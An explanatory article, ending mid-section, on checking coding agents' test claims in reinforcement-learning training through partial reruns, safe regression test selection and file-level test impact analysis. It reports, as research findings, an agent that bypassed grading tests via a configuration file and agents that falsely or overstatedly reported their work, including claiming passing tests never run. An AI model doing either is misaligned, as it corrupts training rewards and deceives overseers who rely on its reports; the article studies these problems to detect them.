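# Checking an agent's test results by rerunning only some of the tests

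## Test suites, claims about them, and the cost of rerunning everything

A regression test checks whether something that worked before a change to a program still works after it. Software projects accumulate these tests, often a few with each new feature or repaired bug, and developers run the whole collection, called the test suite, when they change the code. This takes seconds in a small project, but *Lessons learned from replicating a study on information-retrieval based test case prioritization* (2022) notes that running full regression suites is expensive for larger systems, and much of the research on regression testing is about how to run fewer tests or run the important ones first.

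The same problem arises with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software repository, where it reads and edits files, runs commands, and reports at the end on what it did. The report often contains a test claim, a statement about test results such as "all tests pass". Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the behavior of the better-scoring attempts more likely. To score an attempt, the trainer (the software that runs this process) can do a full rerun, which runs every test in the suite on the agent's final code, or a partial rerun, which runs only some of them. A partial rerun takes less computation but can miss failures. How many it misses depends on how the trainer picks the tests and whether the agent can learn to predict which ones will be run.

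### From test results to a training signal

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon runs rollouts and tests the results. Their service created the sandboxes (isolated environments) for 122 training runs there in two weeks of October 2026. Each task supplies an issue (a written description of a problem to solve), a repository at a fixed version, a software image to run it in, and tests. The agent works in a sandbox built from that image. When it stops, the trainer extracts a patch (the list of changes to the code), applies it in a second sandbox, restores the official tests and runs them. The trainer also removes test-configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

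The tests are of two kinds, a distinction that comes from *SWE-bench*. In that paper, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from real changes to 12 Python repositories and ran each task's tests before and after the human developer's fix. A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it, so it indicates whether the bug is gone. A pass-to-pass test, which is the regression test in the strict sense, passes both times and indicates whether the agent broke something else. A SWE-bench task has on average 9.1 fail-to-pass tests and 120.8 tests in all, drawn from test files specified by the benchmark for each task.

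Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, write the usual reward as a formula. Let $U$ be the set of both kinds of test, $C'$ the code with the agent's patch applied, and $V(C',u)$ equal to 1 if test $u$ passes on that code and 0 if it fails. Then

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{u \in U} V(C',u) = |U| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A patch that repairs the bug but breaks one old feature gets a reward of zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. The reward is also only as good as the tests. Yan and colleagues found two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a manually checked subset of the benchmark, where an empty patch passed the official tests.

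To sort tests into the two kinds, the trainer needs stored results from a baseline run, which is a full run on the code before the agent changed it. All rollouts of a task start from the same code, so they can share one baseline run. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a pipeline that collects training tasks across programming languages, runs the whole project suite before and after the reference fix to help detect unintended side effects. It then repeats each task three times and drops those whose results change, to guard against flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code.

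Many of these training systems turn rewards into learning with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each rollout with the others for the same task. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, give the calculation. For a group of $K$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, rollout $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

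where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces the rollout or, if it is negative, discourages it.

If two of eight rollouts pass every test, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If a partial rerun misses the only failing test in a third rollout, that rollout is an accepted failure, meaning it passes the partial rerun but would fail the full suite. The mean rises to 0.375, and the third rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1.29. The advantage of the two rollouts that pass every test falls from 1.73 to 1.29, so training reinforces all three equally.

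If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to learning from test results, even though the trainer ran the tests eight times.

### Working code and true reports

A trainer can rerun tests to reward working code or to check whether the agent's report is true, and these purposes are easy to confuse. The trainer needs only the patch and the tests to reward working code, even if the agent's final message is blank. To check the report, it has to compare that message with what the tests do.

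An agent's report can be accurate even when its code fails. An agent that stops with ten failing tests may correctly report all ten, though its patch gets no credit. An agent may also truthfully report that its own tests passed when those tests were too weak to catch a failure. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features over successive stages, measured how often this second case happens. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own final test passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own test was almost no help in predicting whether the feature worked.

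An agent can also do a task correctly but report it falsely. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that correctly created and committed four new to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the directory held only 10. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports sampled from real sessions between developers and agents. They treat task success and faithful reporting as separate properties that each need their own check.

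The binary reward gives zero both to a failing rollout that admits its failures and to one that claims "all tests pass", so it doesn't favor the honest one. A developer who wants truthful agents has to score the claim as well. Reliable claims can also reduce testing. If the agent has already run the suite and its statements about the results are reliable, the trainer can spot-check those statements instead of rerunning every test.

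### What a rerun can settle

Different claims about test results require different checks. The table assumes a suite of 2,000 tests, none of them flaky, rerun under the same conditions as the agent's original run.

| Claim | Full rerun | Partial rerun |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass now" | Confirms or refutes it | One failure refutes it; passes alone never prove it |
| "Test X passes" | Confirms or refutes it, at needless expense | Confirms or refutes it if X is among the tests run |
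| "1,990 passed and 10 failed" | Confirms or refutes the counts | An eleventh failure refutes it; otherwise the result is an estimate |
| "I ran the suite" | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

The claim "all tests pass" matters most for training because it matches the condition for a reward of 1. A single failing test disproves the claim and sets the reward to zero, so the trainer can stop at the first failure. Confirming that a rollout passes requires running all 2,000 tests, so good agents take more computation to grade. A count is easier to check when the agent names its ten failures, because the trainer can rerun those ten to see whether they fail. This doesn't check the other 1,990.

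Matching the agent's conditions is hard. Yan and colleagues graded the reference patches of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under varied settings, and the verdicts changed for 15 tasks, 11 of them because the sandbox had no outbound network access. Two more were flaky. A failure on rerun is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but weaker evidence that the agent misreported what it saw.

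Rerunning a test suite can't verify an agent's claim that it ran the suite earlier, because an agent that skipped the tests and guessed that they pass could be right. The evidence for the claim is in the log of commands the agent executed. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things, the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any. This comparison doesn't require running any tests. The log also shows whether the agent edited the code after its last test run, in which case the result doesn't apply to the current code. Yang and colleagues found a similar error in an agent that reported a production system "deployed and healthy" based on a check that belonged to an older version.

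A trainer can also find broken code by reading the logs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 misses by coding agents. In at least 43 of them, a test that later failed in grading had appeared by name in the agent's own test output, and was still failing the last time it appeared. The true number is probably higher, since agents often print only summary lines.

Checking test logs and rerunning tests both miss many false reports. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that users had objected to and agents had then conceded were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 overstated what the work achieved, while only 21 misreported the outcome of a check, 13 misreported what the agent had done, and 11 got a quantity wrong. In one case of overstatement, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Rerunning the tests would have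 confirmed every pass. These proportions may not hold for false reports in general, because the collection includes only claims that a user noticed, and false statements about tests that nobody reran may easily have gone unnoticed.

### The running example

The calculations from here on use an invented project. Its suite has 2,000 tests that take 0.6 seconds each, so a full rerun on one machine takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. A training step uses 64 tasks with 8 rollouts each, and for simplicity every task has a suite of this size. Rerunning the full suite for all 512 rollouts takes 10,240 minutes, or about 171 machine-hours. This testing would take 20 minutes on 512 machines, or 2 hours and 40 minutes on 64.

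Twenty minutes is a realistic length for a full test suite. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) measured full suites in the repositories behind SWE-bench and found an average of 23 minutes 49 seconds, with 37 minutes 31 seconds for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Those repositories have far more tests than the invented repository, about 9,000 to 11,800 on average, but each test is faster. The example's training step, however, is larger than those in the experiments whose timings follow. Yan and colleagues usually used four tasks with eight rollouts each, which would take about 11 machine-hours per step with the example's suite.

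### What grading costs beside everything else

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), classifies the repair of repository issues as a task with an executable but expensive oracle, meaning that tests can decide whether a patch is right, but running them takes a lot of resources. The timings that training teams report suggest a much smaller burden.

In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in ordinary containers and in a lighter sandbox of their own. The agent worked for 228 to 277 seconds per rollout on average, with a cap of 300 seconds. Preparing the environment took about 90 seconds with containers and about 23 with the lighter sandbox. Computing the reward took 10 to 16 seconds, or 3% to 5% of the total, so switching to the lighter sandbox saved several times more time than removing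 the tests would have.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar balance between the agent's working time and evaluation time for much longer rollouts. Over 7,680 rollouts, the agent worked for 2,308 seconds on average, and evaluating the reward added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on which of three methods was used. One method was to run the tests. The slowest, at 7.2% of the time per rollout, was the paper's own verifier, a model that explores the repository and judges the patch without executing it. The verifier's advantage is that it doesn't need a working test environment for each repository, which a partial rerun still requires.

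Full reruns are still slow despite these figures. A SWE-bench task comes with about 121 tests on average, from repositories that contain thousands, and a reward computed in 10 to 16 seconds cannot include a run of a 24-minute suite. A team that trains on such tasks is already rerunning only some of the tests, chosen in advance. If the example's 20-minute suite ran after each of the 2,308-second rollouts of Zeng and colleagues, testing would take 34% of the combined time. After the container rollouts of Yuan and colleagues, it would take more than three quarters.

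Adding up durations can still mislead, because large systems do several things at once. In asynchronous training, the learner (the part that updates the model) works on finished, graded groups while other rollouts continue. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous design of this kind for a production model. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), each sandbox returns its pass or fail score without waiting for the other rollouts. Slower grading can also overlap with other work. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses a model to compare all rollouts of a task. This took about 2,000 seconds per group at first and about 600 with a specially trained grader, and it is scheduled alongside the generation of rollouts for other tasks.

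Overlap can hide only some of the delay. Yan and colleagues observe that a rollout waiting for a sandbox still occupies one of a limited number of slots, which can slow the production of finished rollouts. Producing rollouts is often already the bottleneck. In one experiment in *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the total running time even with four times as many graphics processors (GPUs) as training had.

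Yan and colleagues provide the most informative measurements, having traced 3,734 learner steps to find what the learner was waiting for. In three of their production campaigns, the learner spent 65% to 78% of step time waiting for data. For each wait, they identified the rollout whose completion ended it and added up the time that each phase of that rollout took within the wait. Test execution accounted for 8% to 11% of step time when the trainer ran one suite per rollout, and for 38% in a campaign that ran up to two. Obtaining a fresh grading sandbox took another 4.5% to 6.8%. By their calibration, this method understates testing's share by 18% to 34%. Grading therefore still delayed the learner, even though it overlapped with other work.

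The same team also tested whether faster grading speeds up training, which it may not do if another delay then holds training up. Keeping grading sandboxes ready in advance cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. After the first step, the time between learner steps fell by 8.7 seconds on average, but the confidence interval ran from a 38.4-second reduction to a 21-second increase. Three pairs of runs were too few to detect a modest gain, and the reserved processor time more than doubled.

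### When a partial rerun pays

A partial rerun has to save more than it costs to arrange. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) accordingly measures efficiency by the computation spent on choosing tests together with the number of tests chosen. If $N$ is the size of the suite, $t_i$ the running time of test $i$, $S$ the set of tests chosen and $c$ the cost of choosing them, the condition is

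$$c + \sum_{i \in S} t_i < \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i .$$

The selection time $c$ includes a share of any preparation, such as recording which code each test uses. Neither side includes the time to start the grading sandbox, since both kinds of rerun need one. In the running example, 100 tests take one minute to run, so rerunning only those saves time if choosing them takes less than 19 minutes. A cautious method that keeps 1,800 tests and needs three minutes to choose them takes 21 minutes in total, which is longer than running everything.

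Running time also falls by less than the number of tests. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* cut the suites by a factor of more than 1,000, to nine tests on average, but cut the running time by a factor of only 27, to 52 seconds. That is nearly six seconds per test, compared with a fraction of a second in the full suites, presumably because starting a test run takes time no matter how few tests it includes, or because the remaining tests are slow. The 27-fold saving doesn't account for the effort of finding the nine tests.

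Testing must also take up a substantial share of the total time. If that share is $p$ and a partial rerun removes a fraction $r$ of the testing time, the total falls by a fraction $p \times r$. If choosing the tests took no time, running 5% of them would save Yuan and colleagues about 4% of their time per rollout, which would hardly justify accepting even one failure. If the rollouts of Zeng and colleagues used the example's suite, the same cut would save about 32%.

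For a training run on dozens or hundreds of GPUs, the processor time for full reruns is a minor expense, and the 20-minute delay is the larger problem. Yan and colleagues give list prices of $4.752 an hour for a machine with 96 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory, and $160.645 an hour for eight of the B200 GPUs that do the training. Their standard sandbox uses two virtual processors and 8 GiB. At those rates, the example's 171 machine-hours cost about $17 if processors limit how many sandboxes fit on a machine, and about $34 if memory does. A single B200 costs that much to rent for 50 to 100 minutes.

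Splitting the suite over many machines can also reduce the delay. Twenty sandboxes per rollout would finish all 2,000 tests in the example in about a minute, provided that the tests can run independently. If all 512 rollouts finished together, this would take 10,240 sandboxes at once. Amazon's service reached a peak of 11,858 very small sandboxes, and needed 308 seconds to deliver a burst of 10,000 in a benchmark. A large company can therefore avoid some partial reruns by paying for more machines. The case for partial reruns is strongest where suites run for many minutes, rollouts arrive in bursts, and spare machines are scarce.

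## Safe selection: when skipping a test loses nothing

A partial rerun can confirm that the whole suite passes if the trainer knows that the skipped tests passed before the agent's change and that the change can't affect them. Under stated conditions, safe selection picks every test the change could make fail. Researchers developed it in the 1990s for people who maintained C programs. It needs only the code before and after an edit and a record of the old test runs, so a trainer can also use it on an agent's patch.

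### Three nested classes of tests

Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, define three classes of tests by comparing a program before and after a change:

- A fault-revealing test makes the new program produce a wrong output.
- A modification-revealing test makes the old and new programs produce different outputs.
- A modification-traversing test runs code that the change added or altered, or used to run code that the change deleted.

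The trainer wants the fault-revealing tests, because those would refute the claim "all tests pass". No algorithm can identify exactly these tests, or exactly the modification-revealing tests, for every program. The modification-traversing tests are easier to find. An algorithm can find all of them, plus an occasional extra, by looking up which code each test ran before the change, though finding them with no extras is also intractable in general.

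This helps because the classes nest. If $F$, $R$ and $M$ are the fault-revealing, modification-revealing and modification-traversing tests in a suite $U$, then under the conditions discussed below

$$F \subseteq R \subseteq M \subseteq U .$$

If a test passed before and its expected output is still right, any wrong output differs from the old one, so $F$ lies inside $R$. A test that runs the same statements as before, from the same starting point, gives the same output, so every test in $R$ is also in $M$. A method that selects all of $M$ therefore can't miss a failure.

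$M$ can be much larger than $F$. Rothermel and Harrold (1997), in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, examined faulty versions of a small program that replaces text patterns. For one version, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests ran changed code, but only 3 of them revealed the fault. Minimization methods look for the smallest set of tests that covers every changed piece of code. A method that picked one of those 4,658 tests at random would have a 0.064% chance of exposing the fault. Safe selection runs all 4,658, so it is certain to expose the fault, but it skips only 16% of the suite.

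### Inclusiveness, precision, efficiency and generality

Rothermel and Harrold judge selection methods by four criteria. Inclusiveness is the percentage of modification-revealing tests, those whose output changes, that a method selects. If the suite contains $n$ such tests and the method selects $m$ of them, this is $100 \times m/n$, or 100% if the suite has none. Precision is the percentage of the remaining tests, those whose output stays the same, that the method leaves out. Efficiency is the time and storage the method needs, and generality is the range of programs, edits and test setups it can handle.

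Suppose an edit in the running example changes the output of 10 of the 2,000 tests, and a method selects 400 tests, including 9 of the 10. Its inclusiveness is 90%. It leaves out 1,599 of the 1,990 unaffected tests, so its precision is about 80%. For a trainer with a binary reward, the missed test hardly matters, because a failure in any of the other nine would set the reward to zero. But if the edit had broken only the missed test, it would wrongly earn the reward.

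A method is safe if its inclusiveness is 100% for every program, change and suite. Showing this requires a proof, since a method that missed nothing in 500 trials may still be unsafe. A full rerun is trivially safe, but its precision is zero whenever the suite contains unaffected tests. Gaining precision while staying safe is difficult and usually takes more analysis.

When discussing efficiency, Rothermel and Harrold separate work done before a change is finished from work done while people wait for test results. This distinction also suits training, where a trainer can record which code each test uses before any rollout begins, and needs to do so only once per task. Only the comparison of old and new code has to happen while a rollout is waiting to be graded.

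### The algorithm on a small program

The algorithm in the 1997 paper uses a control flow graph, a diagram of a program in which each statement is a node. Arrows called edges lead from each statement to the statements that can run next. An "if" statement has two outgoing edges, one for true and one for false. During the baseline run, a recorder logs which edges each test follows.

The program below averages a list of numbers and returns an error if any of them is negative. It is a simplified version of the one Rothermel and Harrold use.

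```
1  total = 0, count = 0
2  while numbers remain:
3      n = next number
4      if n < 0:
5          return "error"
6      total = total + n
7      count = count + 1
8  return total / count, or 0 if count is 0
```

It has three tests, all of which pass at baseline.

| Test | Input | Expected result | Lines run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | an empty list | 0 | 1, 2, 8 |
| B | −1 | "error" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
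| C | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, then 3, 4, 6, 7, 2 three times, then 8 |

Suppose an agent edits the error branch so that line 5 returns 0. The algorithm walks through the old and new graphs together, comparing the text of each pair of statements:

1. Lines 1 and 2 are the same in both versions, so it continues.
2. At line 2 the path splits. If no numbers remain, line 8 comes next. It hasn't changed and the program ends there, so the algorithm selects nothing on this path.
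3. If numbers remain, lines 3 and 4 come next, and these haven't changed either.
4. At line 4 the path splits again. If n is negative, line 5 comes next, and its text differs. The algorithm looks up which tests followed the edge from line 4 to line 5, finds test B, selects it, and goes no further along this path.
5. If n isn't negative, lines 6 and 7 match and lead back to line 2, which the algorithm has already compared. It stops.

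The trainer runs only test B, which fails because it expects an error and gets 0. Tests A and C never reach line 5, so their old results still hold.

The old record is enough because a test follows the same path through both versions until it reaches the first changed statement. The record doesn't show what the test will do after that, but the algorithm selects every test that reaches a changed statement.

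The algorithm handles deleted code the same way. If the agent removes line 7, line 6 is followed by line 2 instead of line 7, so the algorithm selects test C, the only test that used to go from line 6 to line 7. Test C then fails because the count stays at zero. In the original version of this example, which combines an added statement with a deleted one, many earlier methods missed one of the two affected tests. If the agent instead changes the condition on line 4 to "n > 0", the algorithm selects B and C as soon as it reaches that line. If the agent adds a check at the top of the program, the algorithm selects all three tests.

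The algorithm compares code only as text, ignoring extra spaces. If the agent rewrites line 7 as "count = 1 + count", the algorithm selects test C even though the test's result can't change. Declarations need special treatment because changing a variable to a less precise number type can alter results without changing any statement that uses the variable. The basic algorithm puts declarations at the start of a procedure, so when one changes, it selects every test that enters the procedure. A refined version selects only the tests that reach a statement that uses the affected variable.

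For whole programs, the algorithm follows each call into the called procedure and compares the old and new versions there. If every path through that procedure meets a change, it doesn't look beyond the call, because it has already selected every test that reached the call. With $|U|$ tests and program versions of $n$ and $n'$ statements, the worst-case running time grows with $|U| \times n \times n'$. In every program that Rothermel and Harrold tried, the running time grew only with $|U|$ times the size of the smaller version, and the algorithm selected only tests that traversed a change. The only exceptions they know of are programs they contrived to be exceptions.

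### Four conditions and how ordinary edits break them

The safety proof has two parts. Rothermel and Harrold prove that the algorithm selects every modification-traversing test, and this always holds. They also rely on every fault-revealing test being modification-traversing, which depends on circumstances outside the code. According to the 1996 paper, this requires that the old program handled every test correctly, that someone can tell which old tests are no longer valid, and that everything except the code stays the same between the two runs. A trainer can check these requirements more easily as four practical conditions.

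**Deterministic tests.** A test has to behave the same way every time it runs on the same code. Suppose an agent changes a component so that it leaves a background process running after its own test has finished. Another component's test, which has to finish within a second, now sometimes times out because the background process is using processor time. That test runs no changed code, so the algorithm skips it. A full rerun can miss the failure too, because it checks only the timing that happens to occur. Rothermel and Harrold make a similar point, and suggest finding ways to control such tests rather than giving up on the condition.

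Safe selection requires an unchanged environment. Suppose an agent raises a library's version number in the project's dependency list. The algorithm selects no tests because no statement in the project's own code has changed, but any test that uses the library could now fail. The simplest precaution is to rerun every test whenever a patch touches anything other than source code, such as dependency lists, configuration or data files.

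A partial rerun can also itself change the environment the tests run in. Some tests pass only because an earlier test created a file or database table that they need. If the trainer selects the later test but not the earlier one, the later test fails even when the code is correct. In *Dependent-test-aware regression testing techniques*, Lam, Shi and colleagues (2020) modified regression-testing algorithms to satisfy these dependencies, adding extra tests where necessary. This reduced flaky failures from dependent tests by 65% and slowed test runs by less than 1% on average.

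An old test can become invalid when a task changes the behavior it checks. Suppose a task asks the agent to make a date parser return an empty value for bad input instead of raising an exception. A correct patch will fail an old test that expects the exception, so selecting that test gives the patch a reward of zero. The pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench avoid most of these cases because they also pass after the human developer's fix.

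Safe selection needs a correct record of the baseline run, showing all the code that each test ran and whether the test passed. Many projects test a command-line tool by starting it as a separate process. If the recorder tracks only the test's own process, it misses the code that the tool runs. When an agent later edits the tool, the algorithm finds no test that ran the edited lines, so it skips the tests that could catch a mistake in the edit. A record made on a slightly different version of the code can cause the same error.

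### From a partial rerun to "all tests pass"

With these conditions in place, a partial rerun can confirm a claim about the whole suite. In the notation of the reward formula, $V(C',u)$ is 1 if test $u$ passes on the agent's final code $C'$. Let $C$ be the code at baseline and $S$ the selected tests. The argument has three premises:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{(1)} \quad V(C',u) = 1 && \text{for every } u \in S \\
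&\text{(2)} \quad V(C,u) = 1 && \text{for every } u \in U \setminus S \\
&\text{(3)} \quad V(C',u) = V(C,u) && \text{for every } u \in U \setminus S
\end{aligned}$$

The selected tests pass now. The others passed at baseline, and the change can't affect their results. So $V(C',u) = 1$ for every test $u$ in $U$, which means all tests pass.

The trainer establishes premise 1 by running the selected tests, so that premise is as reliable as any test run. No baseline result applies to tests that the agent wrote or edited. The trainer has to put them in $S$, or replace them with the official versions and leave the agent's own tests out of the claim.

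The trainer checks premise 2 by looking up stored results. When eight rollouts share the example's baseline run, it takes 2.5 minutes per rollout plus any time the recording adds, and less if the task comes up again later in training. The premise is often false because many projects have a few tests that were already failing. If the change can't affect one of those tests, the test still fails, and the trainer can reject the claim "all tests pass" without running anything. The agent's weaker claim that it broke nothing may still be true.

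In repair tasks, the fail-to-pass tests are among these known failures. If an agent's edit can't affect one of them, the bug is still there, and a trainer could in principle reuse the recorded failure without rerunning the test. But there are usually few such tests, so it makes more sense to run them every time than to risk penalizing a good patch because of a gap in the record.

Most of the risk comes from premise 3, because the trainer can't check it without running the skipped tests. It is also harder to establish in Python, the language of the SWE-bench repositories, because a Python program often determines which function a name refers to only while it is running. A tool that only reads the code can therefore miss a connection between a test and an edit.

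In *Names Are All You Need*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) measured how often selection tools pick every test file affected by a change. They took 500 commits (saved sets of changes) from 10 Python projects, added recording code to the changed parts, and ran the tests to see which test files used those parts. They then compared these files with the ones each tool had picked. Their own tool, which follows the names of functions, classes and variables, picked every affected test file for 498 commits (99.6%). BabelRTS, which tracks dependencies between whole files, did so for 383 (76.6%).

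The share of commits with a missed failure should be considerably lower than these figures, because a missed test file is one that ran changed code, and most tests that run changed code still pass. However, this measurement wouldn't count a test that breaks because of a library upgrade as affected, since that test runs no changed project code.

Many coding agents guess at premise 3 when they check their own patches. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of Agentless, a system that records which tests pass before a patch, uses a language model to pick the ones related to the edited code, and rejects any patch that makes one of those fail. This follows the argument above but replaces the dependency analysis with the model's judgment. The survey calls the mechanism unsound in both directions, because the system can accept a broken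 patch if the model misses a relevant test and discard a correct one if the model picks an irrelevant test. Such a check may be good enough for choosing among candidate patches, but a trainer can't conclude from it that the skipped tests pass.

### How many tests safe selection skips

A guarantee is of little use if the method selects nearly every test, as sometimes happened in the early experiments. The last column of the table applies each result to the example's 20-minute suite, excluding the time needed to choose the tests.

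| Programs | Changes | Share of tests selected | Minutes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven C programs, 141 to 512 lines | 132 versions with planted faults | 55.6% (mean) | 11.1 |
| Part of an online game, 49,316 lines | 5 real versions | 4.8% (mean) | 1.0 |
| KornShell, a Unix command interpreter | 30 successive versions | 88.1% (mean) | 17.6 |
| Eight C programs, up to 6,218 lines | one change | 63.8% (median) | 12.8 |
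| The same eight programs | one to ten changes | 98.1% (median) | 19.6 |

The results for the seven small programs and the game come from Rothermel and Harrold. Among the small programs, the average share of tests selected ranged from 43.3% for the pattern-replacement program to 93.6% for a task scheduler. Analysis never took more than 22 seconds, so the method saved time on every program, by between 4% and 53%. Selection also varied widely between edits to the same program. For the pattern-replacement program, the method selected as few as 52 tests for one version and all 5,542 for another.

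The method did far better on the game, cutting testing time by 82% to 93%, or roughly five hours per version. Rothermel and Harrold had to estimate the analysis time because their tools could process only 85% of the program's procedures, but they could determine the number of selected tests exactly. They took the result as support for their guess that selection helps more in larger programs. Size may be only part of the reason. The program waits for a player's command and calls a routine to handle it, and the researchers wrote their 1,035 tests command by command from the game's documentation, so an edit to one command's routine would affect few of the tests.

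In KornShell, by contrast, even the shortest command passes through the code that reads, splits, parses and executes input, so almost any edit affects almost every test. Rosenblum and Weyuker (1996), in *Predicting the Cost-Effectiveness of Regression Testing Strategies*, report that a safe method called TestTube selected every test for 24 of the 30 versions. For three of the other six it selected none, because the edits touched only documentation or code that no test used. Recording a test's coverage also took about 15 times as long as running the test, so the method took more time than it saved even on the versions where it skipped tests.

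They propose a calculation that would have predicted this. Count how many tests run each piece of code, add up the counts, and divide by the number of pieces times the number of tests:

$$\pi = \frac{\sum_{e \in E} (\text{number of tests that run } e)}{|E| \times |U|} ,$$

where $E$ is the set of pieces of code that at least one test runs. The result is the share of the suite that an edit to one piece, chosen at random, would select. In the averaging program above, the counts for lines 1 to 8 are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2. They add up to 15, and $15 / (8 \times 3)$ is 62.5%. For the first version of KornShell the formula gives 87.3%, very close to the 88.1% that TestTube went on to select on average, and the value barely moved across versions.

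A trainer could compute $\pi$ for each task from the baseline record and do full reruns where it is high. The value depends on how finely the record divides the code. For SFIO, a library for reading and writing files, Rosenblum and Weyuker estimate that an edit would select 50.9% of the tests if the record tracks large units such as functions, and 21.6% if it tracks individual statements. The formula also assumes that every piece of code is equally likely to change, but an agent that edits a central function called by every test will trigger a full rerun whatever the average is. Wang and colleagues point out that in Python, editing top-level code that runs whenever a test imports the package has the same effect.

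Safe selection also tends to skip fewer tests as edits accumulate. Kim, Porter and Rothermel (2000), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Application Frequency*, combined up to ten faults in each of eight C programs and applied several selection methods to each combination. With one change, the algorithm of Rothermel and Harrold selected a median of 63.8% of the tests, but over all combinations the median was 98.1%. TestTube's medians were 92.2% and 99.3%. Training has an advantage because the trainer compares one patch at a time with the baseline, whereas in ordinary development changes pile up between test runs. A patch that fixes one function resembles the single-change case, but one that adds a feature across a dozen files may leave almost no tests to skip.

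Some recent results on agents' patches are much more favorable. *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that selecting tests by recorded coverage cut their number by 66% to 99% on GSO, a set of code-optimization tasks. But for tightly connected programs and large patches, safe selection can take nearly as much computation as a full rerun. A trainer who needs to save more has to accept some risk of missing a failure. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, that risk was often modest. After a single change, a random quarter of the suite typically caught more than 80% of the faults that the full suite could detect.

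## Test impact analysis: selecting tests from dependency records

Most tools for everyday development use test impact analysis, which chooses tests from a record of the code each test depends on. They usually keep this record by class, file or project rather than comparing programs statement by statement. With coarser records, the tools select more tests than necessary, but the records take less time to make and check. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) describes records of classes or files as the compromise that earlier research favored, because the analysis takes little computation and still skips many tests.

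### Ekstazi: a list of files for each test

Gligoric (2015), in *Regression Test Selection*, presents Ekstazi, a tool for Java projects that several open-source projects adopted. It works in three phases:

1. **Collection.** While a test runs, Ekstazi lists every file the test uses. This includes the compiled code, which Java stores in one file per class, and any other file the test opens, such as a configuration file. Next to each name it stores a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents.
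2. **Analysis.** After an edit, Ekstazi computes the checksums again. If they all match the stored ones, it skips the test. If any differs, it selects the test. It also selects new tests, which have no list yet.
3. **Execution.** Ekstazi runs the selected tests and replaces their lists with new ones.

The analysis needs only the checksums of the old code, not the code itself. Ekstazi leaves line numbers and other debugging information out of the checksum, so adding a blank line to a file usually selects no tests.

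A complete list of a test's dependencies is hard to make. Java loads each class only once per process, so a recorder that tracked only class loading would list a class for the first test that used it but not for later tests. Ekstazi therefore adds instructions to the compiled code that record each test's use of a class. It also lists files that a test looked for and didn't find. If a program uses default settings when a local settings file is missing, and an agent creates that file, Ekstazi selects the tests that had looked for it.

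The list still omits some dependencies. Ekstazi doesn't record anything outside the Java process, such as a network service. If a test uses different files from run to run, the list includes only the files used in the recorded run.

### When a file record selects too much

In an example adapted from Gligoric, a banking program has two classes, Account and SavingsAccount. SavingsAccount inherits Account's fee rule but has its own interest rule.

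| Test | What it checks | Test class | Classes it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fee on an ordinary account | FeeTest | Account |
| 2 | Fee on a savings account | FeeTest | Account, SavingsAccount |
| 3 | Interest on an ordinary account | InterestTest | Account |
| 4 | Interest on a savings account | InterestTest | Account, SavingsAccount |

Suppose an agent edits the interest rule in SavingsAccount. Only test 4 runs that rule. If Ekstazi keeps a list for each test, it selects tests 2 and 4, because both use the changed file. By default it keeps one list for each test class, and both lists include SavingsAccount, so it runs all four tests.

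A record of individual methods would select only test 4, but it could miss other failures. Suppose the agent instead gives SavingsAccount its own fee rule. Test 2 now gets a different fee, but a simple lookup selects nothing because no earlier test ran the new method. The file record selects test 2 because the file has changed. A method record needs extra analysis to handle such cases safely.

That analysis takes time. Gligoric compared Ekstazi with FaultTracer, which records the edges of a control flow graph, on six projects. FaultTracer selected 5% of the tests and Ekstazi selected 14%. But FaultTracer took 279% of the time of a full rerun, including the time for selection and recording, while Ekstazi took 76%.

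### Reading dependencies from code or from a build system

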